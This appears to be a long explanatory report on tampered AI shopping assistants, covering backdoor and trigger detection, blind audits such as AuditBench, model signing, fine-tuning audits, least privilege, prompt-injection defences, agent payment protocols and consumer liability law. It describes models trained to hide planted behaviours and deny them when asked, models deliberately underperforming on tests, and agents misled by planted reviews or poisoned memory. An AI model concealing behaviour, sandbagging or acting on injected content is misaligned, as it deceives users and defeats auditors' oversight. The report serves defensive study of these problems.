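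Shen and colleagues trained the models on reversed examples, which barely helped. Next they rewarded the models for guessing phrases that set off the backdoor. After a short period of this training, the models abruptly began to output their triggers. Filters based on the recovered triggers had an average accuracy of 95.6% in detecting inputs that contained them.

For this method, the defender must have the training data, be able to retrain the model, and know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, because the reward depends on recognising it. A provider could use this method to detect a model that complies with harmful requests. To detect false product advice, the provider would again need an automatic way to tell true answers from false ones.

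### Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. This is closer to a real investigation than a test in which a detector's designers choose the backdoor themselves.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two such exercises. In the first, held in 2025 at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to hide their abilities by doing badly on tests. The investigating team tried ten detection methods, and none could reliably identify the altered models.

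The second, AuditBench (2026), consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One of these is quietly promoting a country's interests, which works much like quietly promoting a brand. The models were also trained to deny the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator questions each model, with or without extra tools, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

The investigator succeeded 53% of the time with the best earlier tool, and 44% of the time with the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. Shenoy and colleagues raised the success rate to 59% with an introspection adapter, a small add-on that makes a model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. To build it, they fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and trained the add-on to make each copy report its own behaviour. Some copies played down fire risks, which is very close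 to concealing a heater's defects.

An adapter tested on two of the models from the British exercise reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not underperforming. The difference is a useful signal where earlier methods had found none, but an investigator couldn't conclude much from a single report.

The 59% figure would be lower in practice. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the investigator never has to decide whether a model is clean. Real auditors do, and the adapter often reports behaviours it was trained on in models that don't have them. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a retailer would have to check up to ten claims about its assistant, most or all of them false.

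The adapter is much better at finding the kinds of behaviour it was trained on. In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, it correctly described 64.4% of new behaviours from those categories but only about 10% of the behaviours in AuditBench. A company mainly worried about concealed product dangers could therefore build an adapter to detect them and expect better results than on AuditBench. Nobody appears to have tried this on a shopping assistant.

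Tampering is also harder to find if it happened before the adapter's designers got the model. For two AuditBench behaviours, 22% and 26% of the model's responses with the adapter disclosed the behaviour when it was absent from the copy used to build the adapter, but only 8% and 10% did when it was already present. A developer who starts from a tampered download would be building the adapter on a copy that already has the behaviour.

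### What each method needs

Most of these methods are available only to people who control the model or its training.

| Method | What it needs | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | Answers, and knowledge of which are right | Anyone |
| Asking the model about itself | Answers | Anyone |
| ConfGuard | Answers with the probability of each token | The operator, and customers whose provider shows them the probabilities |
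| Auditing agent | The training data, and answers from the original and altered models | A company that runs a fine-tuning service, or a business that fine-tunes its own model |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's parameters | Anyone who can download the model |
| Training a model to name its trigger | The training data and parameters, and a test for the bad behaviour | The developer |
| Introspection adapter | The parameters, the original model and hundreds of specially trained copies | A developer or a well-funded auditor |

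A shopper can check for tampering only by examining the assistant's answers. A retailer that rents its assistant from a supplier may have little more to examine, and would have to ask the supplier to run the stronger tests or show records of the model's origin.

Methods that examine training data or parameters also can't find tampering that happens elsewhere, such as the changes to Grok's system prompt or the fake Apollo-9 reviews.

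If a retailer can see only the assistant's answers, the best place to start is probably with ordinary questions about known dangers. The retailer can take the official recall notices for the heaters it stocks and ask the assistant about each one, in several wordings and on different days. The right answers are public, and a dishonest manufacturer would have a reason to target this subject. If the assistant leaves out one company's recalls but reports everyone else's, the retailer has good reason to investigate, even though it can't yet tell whether the cause is the model, the prompt or a web page.

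## Safeguards outside the model and legal responsibility

Tests miss enough tampering that companies need to plan for an assistant that is already compromised. Safeguards that control where the model comes from, what it can do or how it pays can still limit the damage, because they work even if the assistant gives users false information. However, they don't check whether its advice is true.

### Controlling where models and data come from

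Choosing training sources carefully blocks the easiest kind of data poisoning, in which a stranger posts false material on a site anyone can edit. It helps less against a dishonest supplier, whose poisoned examples may pass automated checks, as Boisvert and colleagues' recordings did. A developer who records who supplied each batch of data can at least trace poisoned examples to their source once someone notices them, and retrain without that batch.

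A publisher can protect a finished model by signing it. The publisher runs the model's files through a hash function, which reduces them to a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files came from that publisher and have not changed since they were signed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. Signing should stop a fraudster from passing off a tampered model as a well-known company's if developers check the signature before using the model.

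A signature proves who issued a model, but the publisher may have signed a model that was already tampered with. If poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor, the publisher's signature is still valid. A dishonest publisher can also sign a model it tampered with itself. If a retailer fine-tunes a signed model, the original signature doesn't cover the new files.

Records of changes are mainly a defence against insiders. A company can log every edit to a system prompt or model and require a second person to approve it. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt, but an employee bypassed it. In a better design, the software would load only prompts with a recorded approval. This wouldn't help if the company's managers wanted the deceptive prompt.

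### Auditing a fine-tuning job

A retailer that pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model usually can't see what the company did. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AFTUNE for auditing the work without revealing the model's parameters. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The cloud company records the state of the model at the edges of each block and sends the retailer a hash of every record, so the retailer can detect any later changes to the records. After training, the retailer picks some blocks, and protected hardware at the cloud company recomputes them and compares the results with the records.

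The provider has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the client will check. If it has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, each check has about a 10% chance of landing on a tampered block, and ten checks would catch the provider about 65% of the time. The table shows some of the detection rates that Jin and colleagues calculated for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| What the provider does | What the client checks | Chance of detection |
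|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% of blocks, at random | 99.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 20% of blocks, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | Half as many blocks, all where data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% of blocks, at random | 50.0% |

These rates come from a formula, not from trials against people trying to cheat. In the researchers' tests, fine-tuning the Llama model took 18% to 36% longer, depending on block size, and the records for 2,048 training examples filled 131 to 201 gigabytes.

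AFTUNE can also confirm that a later answer came from the audited model, which would expose a provider that had swapped in another one. This check requires the provider to run the model at higher numerical precision than the 16-bit format the researchers tested, because rounding errors in that format could hide deliberate changes.

AFTUNE's audit does not check the client's data or the starting model. If a labelling firm had poisoned the retailer's examples, a provider that trained on them as instructed would still pass. AFTUNE therefore protects against a dishonest provider, but not against a dishonest supplier or a backdoor in the original model. The provider also has to agree to use it.

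### Limiting what the assistant can do

A shopping assistant that has no access to a customer's date of birth can't leak it, whatever instructions a planted review contains. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. It limits the damage from every attack route, including altered parameters, because ordinary software enforces it. Kankaala's agent could give away a Social Security number only because she had stored one in its memory. Telling the model to be careful is weaker protection, since agents in Liu's tests sometimes shared details that the user had told them to ask about first.

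Many people give their agents far more access than this. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. An agent that logs in with the customer's password can usually do whatever the customer can, so to apply least privilege, a bank would have to offer agents a separate, restricted login. Even then, an agent could misuse the access it had, and an assistant could recommend a bad heater without any special access.

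Identity checks and confirmation screens work best outside the chat, where the assistant can't skip or change them. According to the attackers, multi-factor authentication protected accounts against the Instagram takeovers. A bank's own confirmation screen could show a customer that the payment for a heater is going to a private individual. But the screen wouldn't help someone who has already accepted false advice, because that person would confirm the purchase willingly. People may also stop reading such screens if they see too many.

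Separating instructions from fetched content is a defence against indirect prompt injection. In one design, a model that sees only the user's request plans the steps, and another model reads the web pages but can't call any tools. If a page contains a planted command to send money, the model that reads it can't carry it out. Google DeepMind researchers built a system on this principle, called CaMeL, in 2025. It completed 77% of tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This design doesn't stop plain falsehoods, so the fake Apollo-9 articles could mislead such a system without containing any instructions.

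Memory that users can read and edit offers some protection against memory poisoning. A user who finds a note calling an unfamiliar company a trusted source can delete it. But few users are likely to check their memories unless the assistant asks before saving something or shows which memories influenced an answer. Reading the memory also can't reveal a preference that somebody trained into the model.

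### Signed purchases

Google launched AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, in 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a buyer has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of buying.

If the buyer is present, the agent assembles an order and the shop signs the details, including the price. The buyer then sees the final order on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not use a language model, and signs two mandates there. The Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy these items, and the Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. A hash ties the payment to that order, so a thief can't use it for another.

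If the buyer is absent, they sign limits in advance, such as one heater for under $80. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key. Before the purchase goes through, ordinary software at the shop and the payment companies checks that it fits the limits. In both cases, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. That is a sensible starting point, given how often planted content worked on shopping agents. If an agent is tricked into choosing a bad product, AP2 relies on the signed limits to cap the loss. The limits cap only the payment, so they would not cover the damage if a $70 heater with a fire defect burned down a house.

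The cap also depends on nobody using the same authorisation twice. AP2 forbids agents to sign overlapping purchases, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to reject them. A payment company that doesn't check would be trusting the agent to obey the rule, although AP2 otherwise assumes that agents may be hostile.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of AP2, concludes that a manipulated agent can produce transactions that are "cryptographically valid" but do not reflect what the user wanted. Suppose an assistant hides a heater's recall from a buyer, who then signs for the purchase. The signature correctly shows that the buyer agreed to that heater at that price. It may weaken the buyer's complaint, because the seller can use it as proof that the buyer got what they asked for.

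There is little evidence yet of how AP2 performs in practice. In July 2026, *AP2*, a documentation page from the website-testing company Lumar, described the protocol as in early pilots. Google had donated it in April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets secure login standards.

### Identifying the agent

Visa (2025) announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with the internet company Cloudflare to help shops tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. An approved agent signs each request to a shop. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The signed request also indicates that the agent wants to look at or buy a product and whether the customer already has an account, and it can include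 payment details.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells shops that a valid signature shows a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. "Trustworthy" here means Visa has approved the agent. An approved agent that has been misled by a planted review would produce the same valid signature as one that hasn't. A shop could therefore block an impostor but still receive orders based on false advice.

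The protocol mainly protects shops from malicious agents, but shoppers also need protection from fraud by shops. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns that criminals can build counterfeit shops specifically to fool AI agents, and that these may pass automated security checks. Visa's launch announcement gives figures for the growth of AI traffic to shops but none for fraud prevented.

Visa and Mastercard have since released more products for managing the risks of AI agents. They are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). With a shared system, shops would not have to support several registries, but they still could not judge the quality of an agent's advice from its identity.

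### The warning from six banks

On September 22, 2026, six banks warned that shopping through AI agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of customers' data. They were Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. The banks supported the technology but said it was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to a Reuters story published in The Express Tribune as *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They said customers did not know whether an agent would act in their interests, or whom to approach if something went wrong.

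The banks worried that agents might ask for customers' card details and type them directly into websites, or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. They planned to propose that companies disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, explain more clearly how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data better. They also wanted an auditable record of what the customer asked for and authorized, and of what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

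Such a record would help most if it included the pages and offers the agent saw. An agent's explanation of its decision can be wrong, as it was in Li and colleagues' tests. An investigator could then check whether those pages included a recall notice.

Banks have an interest in this because they often have to refund customers after fraud and may lose business to newer payment services. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that financial technology and payment companies were already moving ahead. The issue is also becoming more urgent for shops. The British retailer John Lewis said in September that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

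### Consumer law in the US and EU

A seller who plants false product claims for an assistant to repeat is probably breaking existing consumer protection laws. In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, including statements and omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has also banned fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and company-controlled review sites falsely presented as independent. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also prohibits misleading claims and omissions, and it classifies fake reviews and undisclosed payment for higher search rankings as always unfair.

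The legal position is harder for a retailer whose assistant hides a recall because someone else tampered with the assistant. Section 5 doesn't require intent, so the retailer could in principle be responsible for misleading its customers even though it was also a victim. A regulator would probably consider whether the retailer had taken reasonable precautions and how quickly it corrected the assistant. The deception could also be difficult to prove, because the customer may have no copy of the answer and the assistant may give an investigator a different one.

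### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components used in training. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone these requirements. The table shows the provisions most relevant to a tampered assistant.

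| Provision | Whom it affects | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive AI that distorts people's decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | Anyone who supplies or uses such a system | February 2, 2025 |
| Adversarial testing, security and reporting of serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2, 2026 |
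| Data quality and protection against poisoning in listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | Mainly the system's provider | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| The same duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Mainly the system's provider | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

An ordinary shopping assistant is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the rules on poisoning would generally not apply to it, even after 2027. The ban on deceptive AI could apply, but only if the harm is significant. Hiding a fire risk might qualify, but steering someone to a slightly worse heater probably wouldn't. The Act therefore protects users least against the small, repeated frauds that assistants make easy.

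### China's response to GEO

Cheng reported that China had no regulations specifically on GEO when the Apollo-9 demonstration aired in March 2026. The country's market regulator had just included AI-generated content in its priorities for advertising. Li Fumin, a researcher at Shandong University of Finance and Economics, argued that using GEO to promote products in this way amounts to false advertising and unfair competition, and violates consumers' rights by showing them marketing without their knowledge.

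Song Xiangqing, vice-president of the Commerce Economy Association of China, wanted a new law against deliberately polluting the sources AI systems use, and suggested a "white list" of trusted sources. The list would make it harder to influence assistants through thousands of newly created accounts. But it would also favour established companies over small honest sellers, and whoever kept it could decide which criticisms of a product an assistant finds.

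### Who pays when a third party corrupted the assistant

The culprit should pay, but victims will often be unable to identify who planted a review or poisoned a dataset, or to recover money from a culprit in another country. Victims would then seek compensation from the companies involved.

The operator is the most obvious target for a legal claim because it offered the assistant to its customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But nobody had tampered with that chatbot. An operator that was itself deceived could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and could try to recover its losses from its supplier if their contract allows it.

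The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defect contributed to the damage, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the victim because a third party also contributed. This rule could apply to a developer whose weak security let an attacker in. But the directive compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a customer who merely overpaid for a heater would get nothing under it. It also excludes pure information, so it is unclear whether an assistant's false statement about a recall counts as a software defect.

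In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Courts have not settled whether it also protects the developer of an assistant that repeats a seller's lie in sentences the model composed.

Under payment law, who pays for an AI agent's mistaken purchase may depend on whether the customer authorised it. In *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, the law firm Hogan Lovells warns that payment companies may have to refund customers who claim that their agent bought something they never asked for, even if the goods arrived. CBA, a trade group for US banks, describes the opposite risk. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer who gives a card to another person may be liable for that person's purchases, even unintended ones. If an AI agent counts as that other person, the customer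 might have to pay for its mistakes.

Signed mandates would settle some of these disputes by showing what the customer had authorised. But they could leave a deceived customer worse off, because a purchase made on false advice is still authorised. Visa's zero-liability guarantee, for example, covers unauthorised charges. A cardholder can often dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, but that doesn't help if the seller described the heater accurately and the assistant misled the buyer.

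The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers, calls liability unresolved. It reports that far more retailers are paying attention to the issue than feel they have the guidance they need. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that in December 2026 regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were fair.

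### Where lawmakers could place the duties

The case for placing legal duties on model developers is that they control the training data and can inspect the parameters. A developer that removes a backdoor protects every company using its model, which is far more efficient than having thousands of retailers look for the backdoor. The main objection is that developers lose control once others can change the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't prevent a stranger from retraining a copy, and making the developer liable for every copy could end the release of such models. A narrower duty to secure the original, digitally sign it and keep records of its training would avoid most of this problem.

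Operators choose the model, write the system prompt and decide what the assistant can access. They also profit from its use and hold the logs that an investigation would need. But a small retailer that rents an assistant can't examine its parameters, so a duty to guarantee an untampered model would be unrealistic. The retailer can still require a separate identity check before the assistant resets a password, or test the assistant against public recall notices. A duty to limit permissions seems the easiest to justify, because operators could meet it without being able to detect a backdoor, and it would also reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes.

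Sellers are responsible for many of the false claims, and marketplaces, review sites and model-sharing sites can remove them or ban the accounts behind them. This would protect people whichever assistant they use, but telling fraud from legitimate promotion at scale is difficult. A site facing heavy fines for missing a fake review may also delete honest complaints about a dangerous heater, leaving assistants with less reliable information about it. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by penalising sites for ignoring specific, well-supported reports instead of for every fake they miss, although some fakes would then stay up until somebody reported them.
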